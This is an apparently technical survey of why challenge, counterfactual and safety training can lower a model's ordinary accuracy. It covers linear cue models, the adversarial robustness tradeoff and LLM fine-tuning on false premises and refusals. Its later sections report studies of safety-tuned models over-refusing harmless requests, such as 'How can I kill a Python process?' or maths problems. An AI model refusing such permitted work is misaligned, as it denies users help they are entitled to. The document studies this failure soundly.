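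A model that switches from the cue to the signal gains 30 points of accuracy on the challenge data and loses 10 points on the original data. Neither forgetting nor incorrect labels cause this loss. More data would not prevent it, because no rule that uses these two features can score above 90% on the original data, and no rule that ignores the cue can score above 80%.

The size of the loss is a poor measure of how much the model relied on the cue. The model followed the cue on every example before the switch, but its accuracy fell by only 10 points because the signal gives most of the same right answers. If the signal were right 88% of the time, the loss would be 2 points, even though the model had relied on the cue just as completely. If the signal were always right, the best rule would follow it in both datasets, and accuracy would not fall.

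Now suppose that the training data are a mixture, that a share m of the examples are original, and that the model can't tell which ones. Following the signal is right on 80% of the mixture. Following the cue is right on

0.9m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.5 + 0.4m

of it, which is more than 80% only if m is above 75%. Challenge examples therefore change nothing until they make up a quarter of the data, and then original accuracy drops by 10 points at once. A real model has many cues of different strengths, so its accuracy would probably fall more gradually. But a training set that is half challenge data, as in most of the size-matched comparisons, is well past the threshold in this example.

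A model that can recognise the source of each example can follow the cue on original examples and the signal on challenge examples, scoring 90% on the former and 80% on the latter. BERT might do this with film reviews, since it could tell many revised ones from the originals.

When counterfactual edits change the label but leave the cue in place, the cue becomes associated with the opposite label, as happened with "romantic" in the revised film reviews. In this example, a model trained only on edited examples does best by predicting the opposite of the label the cue originally indicated, which scores 90% on edited examples and 10% on original ones. With equal numbers of original and edited examples, the cue doesn't help predict the label, so the best rule follows the signal.

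### Many features, only some of them edited

Real models combine many features, and an editor rarely changes all of those that matter. Joshi and He analyse this case with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has genuine features x_r, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features x_s, whose relation to it can change:

x_r = yμ_r + noise
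x_s = yμ_s + noise

The noise is Gaussian, and the vectors μ_r and μ_s set how strongly the features depend on the label. The learner predicts y with a weighted sum of the features and chooses the weights by least squares. With unlimited original data, the weights are

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹μ

where Cov(x, x) is the matrix of covariances between the features, and μ is μ_r and μ_s put together. Nothing in the original data distinguishes genuine from spurious features, so both get weight. If the noise has variance 1 and μ_r and μ_s each have length 1, the weights are μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. A model that used only the genuine features would have the weights μ_r/2 and 0.

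An ideal edit moves the genuine features to the average position of the opposite label, a shift of −2μ_r for a positive example, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined set of original and edited examples, the spurious features then occur equally often with both labels, so least squares gives them zero weight. This works only if the edit changes the genuine features. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using images of coloured digits, where certain digits usually have certain colours. Cutting the images into patches and recombining them produces new images, but each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour.

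Suppose editors change only some of the genuine features. The genuine features they leave unchanged then also occur equally often with both labels, so they get zero weight. This case formalizes the edit that changes "eating" to "drinking" and so makes the number of children look irrelevant.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a condition under which incomplete edits are worse than none. Let a be the squared length of the edited part of μ_r, which is the edited features' share of the squared signal. They compare each model's output with that of the ideal model, on test data where the genuine features are unchanged but the spurious features are pure noise. The mean squared difference is 1/6 for a model trained without edits. According to the proposition, a model trained with incomplete edits has a mean squared difference above 1/6 if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

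This threshold is too high. In the last step of the proof, Joshi and He leave out the covariance between the edited and the unedited genuine features, which isn't zero because both depend on the label. Including it makes the mean squared difference after incomplete edits 1/2 − a/(1 + a), which equals 1/6 when a is 0.5. A second analysis, by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, also supports a threshold of 0.5. They use the same kind of Gaussian features with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to find the best dividing line between two groups, and measure the angle between each learned rule and the ideal one. When μ_r and μ_s have length 1, their formulas make the two angles equal at a = 0.5. The proposition's main conclusion, that edits covering too few of the genuine features are worse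 than no edits, still holds after the correction.

In Proposition 1's test data, the spurious features no longer carry any information, so these are not the original data. Accuracy on the original data can be calculated from the same equations. For a rule with weights w and data whose average positions for the two labels are +m and −m, accuracy is Φ(w·m/|w|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The percentages below come from this formula and don't appear in the paper. They assume that the noise has variance 1 and that μ_r and μ_s each have length 1.

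| Training data | Original data | Spurious features are noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| With edits to all genuine features | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| With edits to half of the squared signal | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Complete edits lower accuracy by 8 points on the original data and raise it by 8 points where the cue has stopped working. Edits to half of the signal lower accuracy by 16 points on the original data and don't raise it elsewhere. Half of the 16-point loss comes from genuine features that the model should have kept. Both models started from the same weights, but someone who saw only the original accuracy might conclude that the model given incomplete edits had relied more on spurious cues.

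The loss also depends on how much the cue adds to the genuine features. If μ_r has length 2 instead of 1, complete edits lower original accuracy from 98.7% to 97.7%. If it has length 3, the drop is less than a tenth of a point. BERT often lost less than older networks, perhaps simply because it makes better use of the genuine features, so a cue adds little.

Fan and colleagues suggest that sentiment data has few genuine features, so edits cover most of them, while edits to inference data cover a smaller share. This fits the earlier results, in which training on revised film reviews improved BERT's accuracy on other kinds of review, but training on revised SNLI pairs did not improve RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI.

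In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replaced words in the training text with noise, except in the passages that people had marked as deciding the label. For a word-count classifier of film reviews, this lowered accuracy on IMDb by about 10% but raised it on Yelp reviews by 1.5%. The unmarked words had apparently been acting as spurious cues. For BERT on natural language inference, the same treatment lowered accuracy by 6.2% on the original data and by 2.3% to 5.5% on other datasets. The unmarked words in inference pairs therefore seem to include genuine features, or cues that the datasets share, although noise also makes text unnatural, which could itself lower accuracy somewhat.

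Kaushik and colleagues also explain why a model might use a cue that has no effect on the label. In their model, a genuine feature causes the label, and a spurious feature shares a cause with the genuine one. Least squares gives the spurious feature zero weight if the learner observes the genuine feature exactly, but if the learner observes it with error, the spurious feature becomes useful as a second, indirect measurement of it. With every coefficient and variance in their equations set to 1, this error changes the genuine feature's weight from 1 to 0.6 and the spurious feature's from 0 to 0.2. They argue that learning imperfect representations from limited text has a similar effect to measurement error, but they call the analysis speculative.

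All these linear models add up their features, so several matches can outweigh a mismatch. But in natural language inference, one mismatch can be enough for a contradiction, however many other words match. A network can learn this rule, and may then lose less accuracy from incomplete edits than the linear model predicts.

### A conflict that more data would not remove

Much of the theory about these losses comes from image classification, where the challenge examples are ordinary images with pixels changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. In adversarial training, researchers generate such changes throughout training and teach the model to give each altered image its original label. Robust accuracy, the counterpart of challenge accuracy, is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the worst change of a given size.

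*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Against ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, the average loss of original accuracy was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. When only exact design matches were counted, it was between 4 and 14 points. Only two of the adversarially trained models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

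In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution in which a loss is unavoidable. The label y is again +1 or −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, for example 0.95. The other d features are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is very small, so each is barely better than a guess, but their average can be almost always right. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time and the average 99.9%.

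An adversary who can shift every feature by 2η, which is 0.06 here, can move the weak features to where they would normally be for the opposite label. Averaging them then almost always gives the wrong label. The shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1, so a classifier that follows it is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves in Theorem 2.1 that a classifier with original accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that scores 99% on ordinary data can't score above 19% under attack. The factor of 19 comes from the inputs on which the strong feature and the weak features point to different labels. These inputs make up 5% of ordinary data, where the strong feature is wrong on them, and 95% of attacked data, where it is usually right.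 They look the same to the classifier in both cases, so each point of original accuracy it gives up on them gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

This model repeats the signal-and-cue illustration, with the strong feature as the signal and the average of the weak features as the cue. Their Theorem 2.2 shows that, for a standard linear classifier with slightly stronger weak features and p no higher than 0.975, ordinary training gives over 99% original accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. The conflict remains with unlimited data. The weak features need not be causally spurious, because the label produces them in the same way as the strong one. They differ from the strong feature in that an adversary can easily reverse them.

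Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't have such a distribution. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four datasets, as the largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while researchers usually allow changes of up to 0.031 on the same scale. The other datasets were similar, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

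Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to size r. It assigns each image to the nearest class, and a change of size r can't bring the image closer to another class. In the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap, and their theorem assumes changes as large as the distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to image classification and blame the training methods. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of CIFAR-10's training images correctly but only 83.5% of its test images, compared with 93.8% of test images for ordinary training. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised test accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2%.

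Their theorem establishes that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this objection with a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate ordinary classifier is easy to learn. The paper warns against inferring from these two facts that a robust classifier is learnable too. Tsipras and colleagues had already acknowledged that people seem to be both accurate and robust, but argued that networks might still get part of their accuracy from features that people ignore, and would lose that part in adversarial training. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites their explanation, alongside a related one based on predictive but fragile features.

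The distance measurements have no direct counterpart for counterfactual text. Editors deliberately keep examples with different labels close together, so a review that calls a scene the "worst ever" differs by one word from one that calls it the "wildest ever". A careful reader can still classify both correctly, but not because they are far apart.

### Losses that come from having too few examples

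Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also start from the fact that people classify the altered images correctly. They add that modern networks can represent almost any rule, so neither a conflict in the data nor a limitation of the network seems to explain the loss. They therefore look for the cause in the limited number of training examples.

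In their model, the learner predicts a number rather than a class. The target is a weighted sum of the features, without noise, and every extra training example has the correct target, so one linear rule is perfect for both ordinary and altered examples. But there are fewer examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, roughly as gradient descent is known to do in simple models.

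Suppose a learner has three features and one ordinary training example, (0, 0, 1). This example determines the third weight but gives no information about the other two, which the learner sets to zero. Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target determines the sum of the first two weights, and the learner splits that sum equally between them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true weights are 1 and 0, and that the average squared value in ordinary data is 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second. Before the extra example, only the first weight was wrong, by 1, and the expected squared error was 1. Afterwards, both weights were wrong by 1/2, and the expected squared error was (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. A correct example nearly tripled the error on ordinary data because it led the learner to put weight on a feature that has no effect but varies a lot.

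Their Theorem 1 gives the general result. The reduction in ordinary error from the extra examples is

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

where v is the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly determine, w is the part that no example determines, and Σ is the matrix of average products of the features in ordinary data. The term vᵀΣv is never negative, and it is the benefit of learning something new. The term 2wᵀΣv can be negative, because fitting the new examples can increase the error in directions that remain unseen. In the example with three features, the benefit is 2.75 and the other term is −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75.

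According to Raghunathan and colleagues, the error can't rise if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, or if the training examples together determine every weight. Adding a single example also can't raise it if that example lies along an eigenvector of Σ, a direction in which the data vary independently of all the others. Since enough varied examples would determine every weight, this kind of loss should shrink as the training set grows. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the gap between adversarial and ordinary training did shrink with more labelled images.

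Tsipras and colleagues had instead found that adversarial training improved original accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, and lowered it only as the training set grew. The benefit was weaker on CIFAR-10, but both groups tested that dataset with the same kind of change, so neither the dataset nor the type of change explains the disagreement by itself. Raghunathan and colleagues also describe a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for small changes, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. An experiment could therefore find either trend, depending on the training set sizes it covers.

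If the loss comes from too little data, unlabelled data might repair it. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained model first labels a large set of new images. A second model then trains on the original and newly labelled images, in both ordinary and altered form. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in their linear setting, with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's ordinary error is never higher than the first's. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 raised original accuracy from 87.3% with adversarial training alone to 91.8% with robust self-training. Ordinary training scored 95.2%, so the extra images recovered a little over half of the loss. Yang and colleagues note that the method doesn't remove all of the loss, particularly when it uses only labelled data.

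### Removing a cue that adds no information

The same mathematics applies to spurious cues. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, describe two earlier explanations for why removing a cue can lower accuracy. The genuine features may be too noisy to give the best accuracy alone, as in the illustration with the signal and the cue, or removing the cue may also damage them. Khani and Liang show that accuracy can fall even when neither is true.

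In their model, the target is again an exact weighted sum of the genuine features z. The spurious feature s is another weighted sum of z, so it adds no information to z. For example, let the target be 2z₁ + 2z₂ and let s be z₁ + αz₂, where α is any number. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2.

A learner without the spurious feature s gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. A learner with s can fit the example with smaller weights, 1 for z₁ and 1 for s. Its prediction is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. This gives z₂ an implicit weight of α, even though z₂ doesn't vary in the training data. The true weight of z₂ is 2, so using s lowers the error if α is between 0 and 4 and raises it if α is below 0 or above 4. The spurious feature helps when its relation to the target in the training data also holds, at least roughly, in directions that the training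 data don't cover.

Their Proposition 1 makes this exact for any number of features. The learner gives s the weight

ŵ = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

where θ and β are the true weights of the target and of s, and Π keeps only the directions that the training examples cover. Let c be the weight on s that would give the lowest test error in the directions they don't cover. Using s lowers the test error exactly when ŵ lies between 0 and 2c. In the example ŵ is 1 and c is 2/α, which gives the same range for α.

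Khani and Liang also prove that removing s can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features, even if s and the target are independent in both the training and the test data. Balancing a word across the labels, as Gardner and colleagues propose, therefore doesn't determine whether removing the word would raise or lower a model's error.

They then trained classifiers with and without a cue on three datasets, using only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples.

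| Task | Cue withheld | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the left digit of a pair | Label of the right digit | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Decide whether a celebrity wears lipstick | Whether the person wears earrings | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Decide whether a comment is toxic | Identity terms, such as "gay" | 90.1 | 89.0 |

The digits are the clearest case because the left image is almost enough to determine the answer by itself. The right digit matched the left in 90% of pairs. Without the right digit's label, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on pairs with equal digits and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on pairs with different digits. A model with enough data should lose no accuracy without that label, and the gap between the models with and without it did shrink with more training examples. In the lipstick data, accuracy changed more within groups than on average, falling by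 11 points for people with both lipstick and earrings and rising by 26 for people with earrings only.

The toxic-comment example is less clear. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic only in combination with certain identity terms, and that annotators had labeled some harmless statements about being gay as toxic. Part of the loss occurs because the model's predictions differ from these biased labels, and more data from the same annotators would not remove it.

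Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. In an example with two spurious features that were correlated in the training data, dropping one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. Challenge examples that cancel a single well-known cue could have the same effect. Original accuracy might then hardly change, even though the model still depends on spurious cues.

Varying the amount of training data is one way to tell these causes apart. A loss caused by too few examples should eventually shrink as the training set grows, while a loss caused by an imperfect signal should remain. The share of challenge examples has to stay fixed, because a falling share can also make the model rely on its old cue again. The film-review experiment by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton can't separate the two causes, because the larger training set also had a much smaller share of revised reviews.

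## Large language models trained on counterfactual premises and adversarial prompts

A large language model is trained first to continue text from a huge collection of documents and then to follow instructions, and people use it for many tasks. Unlike the classifiers in the earlier experiments, it has no single standard test set, so its "original distribution" is defined more loosely, for example as the facts stored in its parameters or the ordinary requests people send it. Researchers choose a benchmark to represent these and compare scores before and after the extra training. The choice matters because the same training can leave the score on one benchmark almost unchanged and lower the score on another by 20 points.

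### Questions with a false premise

A counterfactual premise here is a false statement that the model should assume, not an edited example. For instance, a prompt might say to suppose that Paris is in Italy, then ask which country the Eiffel Tower is in. To answer "Italy", the model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France and still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris.

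In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a premise and asked whether one event causes another. Guessing would be right half the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with step-by-step explanations, and tested the newer GPT-5 without fine-tuning.

| Premise | Example | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
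|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High | Higher than GPT-4o before |

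GPT-4o's accuracy rose in three of the four scenarios and stayed at 90% or above in the fourth. The gain was smallest where the premise contradicted the model's existing knowledge, which was where improvement was most needed. But when Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, its accuracy on questions with irrelevant premises fell. They suggest the difference in size may explain the opposite results.

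The fall in Llama's accuracy is the closest thing in these tests to a loss of original accuracy, because the right answer to a question with an irrelevant premise is the one already stored in the model. But the fall doesn't show that the model lost this knowledge, since a model that had learned to use every premise would do worse on these questions even if it could still answer them without one. Yamin and colleagues state in their abstract that fine-tuning often degrades stored knowledge, and they mention worse performance on standard factual benchmarks in their introduction. But they report no results for the fine-tuned models on such benchmarks or on questions without a premise, so the loss of knowledge is an inference. They also don't give the proportions of "yes" and "no" among the 160 examples, so a shift towards one answer could be part of the explanation, as it probably was in the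 experiments on tables.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the kind of test that is missing here. Its training set mixes facts the model already knows well with facts new to it, and its test set consists of known facts left out of the training. Because the facts have little to do with one another, a drop in accuracy on the left-out facts is direct evidence of forgetting, and the paper reports such forgetting after training on new facts. However, learning those new facts doesn't require the model to set aside what it knows, so the result doesn't show the effect of training on false premises.

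### Small transformers and an invented set of facts

OpenAI trains its models to be factual, which may make them less likely to accept a false premise. To avoid this influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, from scratch on randomly generated facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, as in "the Eiffel Tower's city is Paris". Two-step questions require two linked facts. For example, the Eiffel Tower's country follows from its city, Paris, and Paris's country, France. The first stage of training included all the single facts and some of the two-step questions, and continued until the model could answer two-step questions it had never seen.

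The researchers then fine-tuned the model on two-step questions preceded by a premise. Three types of question were equally common in the training and test data. These are everyday versions of them:

- The premise changes the first step. If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak in Paris?
- The premise changes the second step. If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?
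- The premise is irrelevant. If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?

The model quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. In the everyday versions, it would answer "Spain", "Italy" and "Canada", of which only "Italy" is right. A model that always did this would get about a third of the test questions right. Accuracy on the second type was therefore high at first but fell as training continued, possibly because the model had begun to treat every premise as the first step and recall the second step from memory. This works for the first type of question but not the second.

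Accuracy on questions with an irrelevant premise never became high, even though they made up a third of the fine-tuning data. So missing examples can't be the cause, though they may have been for the tables. The fine-tuned model could combine a premise with stored facts but did not learn when to ignore the premise. GPT-4o mostly made the opposite error, sticking to stored facts. Yamin and colleagues attribute the contrast to the factuality training that commercial models receive.

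Yamin and colleagues also ran a control experiment to test whether any fine-tuning would do similar damage. They started from the same kind of pretrained model and changed only the answer format, so that the model had to write out each relation and entity leading to the final entity. It reached 100% accuracy on the test questions. Writing out the steps requires the stored facts, so fine-tuning doesn't necessarily destroy them. They conclude that generic catastrophic forgetting doesn't explain the failure with premises, though they suspect that learning to override facts makes forgetting worse.

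The control is good evidence that fine-tuning itself doesn't cause forgetting, but it doesn't show whether training on the premises damaged the stored facts. The control's training data agree with those facts, so the model practices recalling them, while two thirds of the premise questions require the model to override one. A more direct check would be to ask the model fine-tuned on premises ordinary questions with no premise. Correct answers would mean that it still had the facts and was misusing the premises.

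Finally, Yamin and colleagues mixed the premise questions into the first stage of training, and accuracy on the worst of the three types approached 100%. The model learned faster with a special marker before each premise question, but didn't need one. A transformer of this size can therefore learn both to use a premise and to ignore it, so the failure after fine-tuning came from the training procedure, not a limit of the network. Yamin and colleagues didn't mix ordinary facts into the fine-tuning stage, which would have shown whether the model needs to see the two kinds of data together or to see the premises early.

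The loss of accuracy in these results is hard to explain in the usual way. With counterfactual tables, a remembered fact was a spurious cue, but here it determines the answer whenever the premise is irrelevant. A model that stops using remembered facts therefore loses information it needs, and it learns the shortcut of repeating the premise's entity from the new data.

### Alarming words as a cue for refusal

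Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. Here the harmful requests are the challenge examples, and the training may make the model worse at answering harmless requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made models much safer with little effect on standard benchmarks. With too many of these examples, the models also refused harmless requests that looked harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

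The clearest parallel with annotation artifacts comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the first words of the questions in VLGuard, a safety training set. "Share" began some of the unsafe questions and none of the safe ones, so every question in the dataset that began with it was paired with a refusal. Before training on VLGuard, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 0.36% of safe questions. Afterwards it refused 4.48% of them, but when the researchers reworded those questions to begin with "Share", it refused 91.76%.

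The model's accuracy on four ordinary image question-answering tests changed by −1.2 to +2.9 points. Neither these tests nor the original safe questions showed how strongly the model relied on the word. Classifiers have the same problem, since a test set without the cue can't show that a model has learned it.

We also can't infer anything about spurious cues in the model's earlier training data from the extra refusals, because the link between "Share" and refusal was in the safety data. Similarly, the link between "more than" and particular labels was in the numerical reasoning set.

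Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how the wording of refusals in training data affects what a model will answer. A typical refusal has a stock sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, followed by the reason. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, with different versions of the refusals. After training on refusals with both parts, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. After training on refusals with only the reason, it answered 71%. It answered 2% of harmful requests on one test after either kind of training, but on another test the reason-only refusals raised the rate from 2% to 6%.

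In a further experiment, they chose five alarming words and trained one model for each, adding the stock sentence only to answers whose request contained that word (about 51 of the 256 answers). They tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word. The table gives the percentage of those requests that the models answered. The last column is the average for the four models whose stock sentence went with a different word.

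| Word in the harmless request | No stock sentence | Stock sentence with this word | Stock sentence with another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 83 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 82.5 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 65.5 |
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88.5 |

All five models trained on the same harmful requests, so differences between the last two columns must come from where the stock sentence appeared. For "drug", "steal" and "shoot", the link between the word and the sentence lowered the figure by 13 to 17 points. The evidence for "kill" and "money" is weaker because a six-point difference is only three requests. For "money", most of the drop occurred regardless of which word the sentence was paired with.

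A stock opening sentence can make a model answer fewer harmless prompts even when the sentence isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim began every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts. With fifteen versions of the refusal sentence, it answered 55%, more than with one fixed sentence but fewer than with none. A fixed opening is apparently easy for the model to associate with superficial features of the request.

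### Harmless versions of harmful requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training teaches models to associate refusal with the harmless wording in harmful requests, such as "Can you help me", as well as with alarming words. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and change as little else as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. The edited requests are counterfactual examples because the edit changes the correct response from refusing to answering.

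A version of Llama 3 with its original refusals removed refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. Adding general instructions and their answers to the training lowered the refusal rate to 71.4%. The rate fell to 45.4% when the researchers reworded the test requests so heavily that some of the original details were lost. This drop supports the idea that the model was responding to wording from the harmful requests.

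Xue and colleagues then trained the model on the harmful requests together with either about 22,000 general examples or 248 of the matched harmless requests. They used ordinary fine-tuning and, separately, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic rule rewards the acceptable ones. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

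| Harmless requests | Before | Fine-tuning, general | Fine-tuning, matched | Reinforcement, general | Reinforcement, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database questions (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10 | 96 | 56 | 67 | 18 |
| Hard prompts from OR-Bench | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |

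The last two tests consist of requests that resemble harmful ones. After reinforcement learning with general examples, the model refused most of these but almost no maths problems or database questions, as we would expect if it had learned cues for harm. After ordinary fine-tuning with general examples, it refused a much broader range of requests, including 96% of school maths problems. Xue and colleagues note that database terms such as "drop" and "inject" look dangerous, but maths problems rarely contain such words, so those refusals are hard to explain. The fine-tuning may have made refusal the default response.

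The matched examples reduced refusals of harmless requests in both settings, but they left the model answering more harmful requests than the general examples did. Before training, the model answered 80% to 86% of the harmful requests, depending on the test. Fine-tuning lowered this to between 0% and 1.4% with general examples and to between 2% and 8% with matched ones. With reinforcement learning, the range was 0% to 8% for general examples and 5% to 25% for matched ones.

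Matched edits thus seem to weaken cues for refusal much as they weaken cues for a classifier's labels. Ordinary examples protect less than they did for film reviews, probably because so few general instructions resemble the harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) takes a related approach, training models to separate harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes. It trains on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, so later XSTest scores measure performance on training data, and only the other tests of whether models refuse harmless prompts measure generalization.

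### Narrow and broad losses

Adversarial training of language models follows the same principle as for image classifiers. Researchers alter harmful prompts, or the model's internal representations of them, so that the model fails to refuse, and then train it to refuse anyway. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. The table leaves out one method because it had used XSTest for training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

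| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts answered, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, four methods | 66.0 | 44.4–46.4 | 63.8 | 61.2–63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, three methods | 74.8 | 38.8–54.4 | 78.9 | 77.3–78.7 |

Both models became much less willing to answer harmless prompts that look harmful, while their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.6 points. A developer who measured only MMLU would have seen almost no decline. The training methods that Hu and colleagues ran themselves also penalized the model for changing its answers to ordinary conversations, which probably limited the damage.

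Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can lose much more accuracy. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests. One set of answers had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. Average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with the short answers and to 56.3% with the long ones. The short answers also reduced the share of harmful answers more, from 60.4% to 0.8%, compared with 30.8% for the long ones.

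The model's accuracy on maths problems could have fallen without any refusals, because it may have learned to reason briefly or forgotten part of how to reason. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that accuracy falls because the model is trained on answers unlike its own. They had the smaller s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and refusals from three safety datasets in its own words, then trained it on either the original or the rewritten versions. Before safety training, its average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% and its average safety score 38.3%.

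| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original answers | Reasoning, reworded answers | Safety, original answers | Safety, reworded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, rewording the answers prevented about three quarters of the loss. The requests were the same in both versions, so cues in the requests can't explain that part of the loss. This clearly limits the comparison with classifiers, because a classifier's training answer is only a label, while a language model also learns from the style and length of the text it has to produce.

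It is less certain that unfamiliar wording was the cause. DirectRefusal has the same short reasoning throughout, and rewording may have made it longer and more varied. On STAR-1, whose answers already contain careful reasoning, rewording prevented only a fifth of the loss. An earlier result better supports Xie and colleagues' explanation. Training on SafeChain lowered two reasoning models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 7 and 8 points. It lowered the score of a third model, from the same DeepSeek family as the model that wrote SafeChain's answers, by only 1 point. But training also reduced the third model's harmful answers less than those of s1.1-32B, so the third model may have changed less overall.

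Reasoning models can also show the narrow loss, refusing more harmless prompts after safety training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts before safety training, 36.4% after training on STAR-1 and 41.2% after another method, SafePATH. Detecting both these refusals and the losses in mathematics requires a refusal test such as XSTest as well as a test of reasoning.

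### Requests without one right response

Unlike challenge data for classifiers, safety training deliberately changes the correct response to some inputs, because a model once rewarded for following every instruction must now refuse some of them. The question about the Python process still has an obvious right response, but for other questions the right response depends on the user's intent. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a celebration or building explosives. If a model starts refusing this question, the refusal may be an error or the policy its developer wanted, and it is impossible to tell which from an accuracy score.

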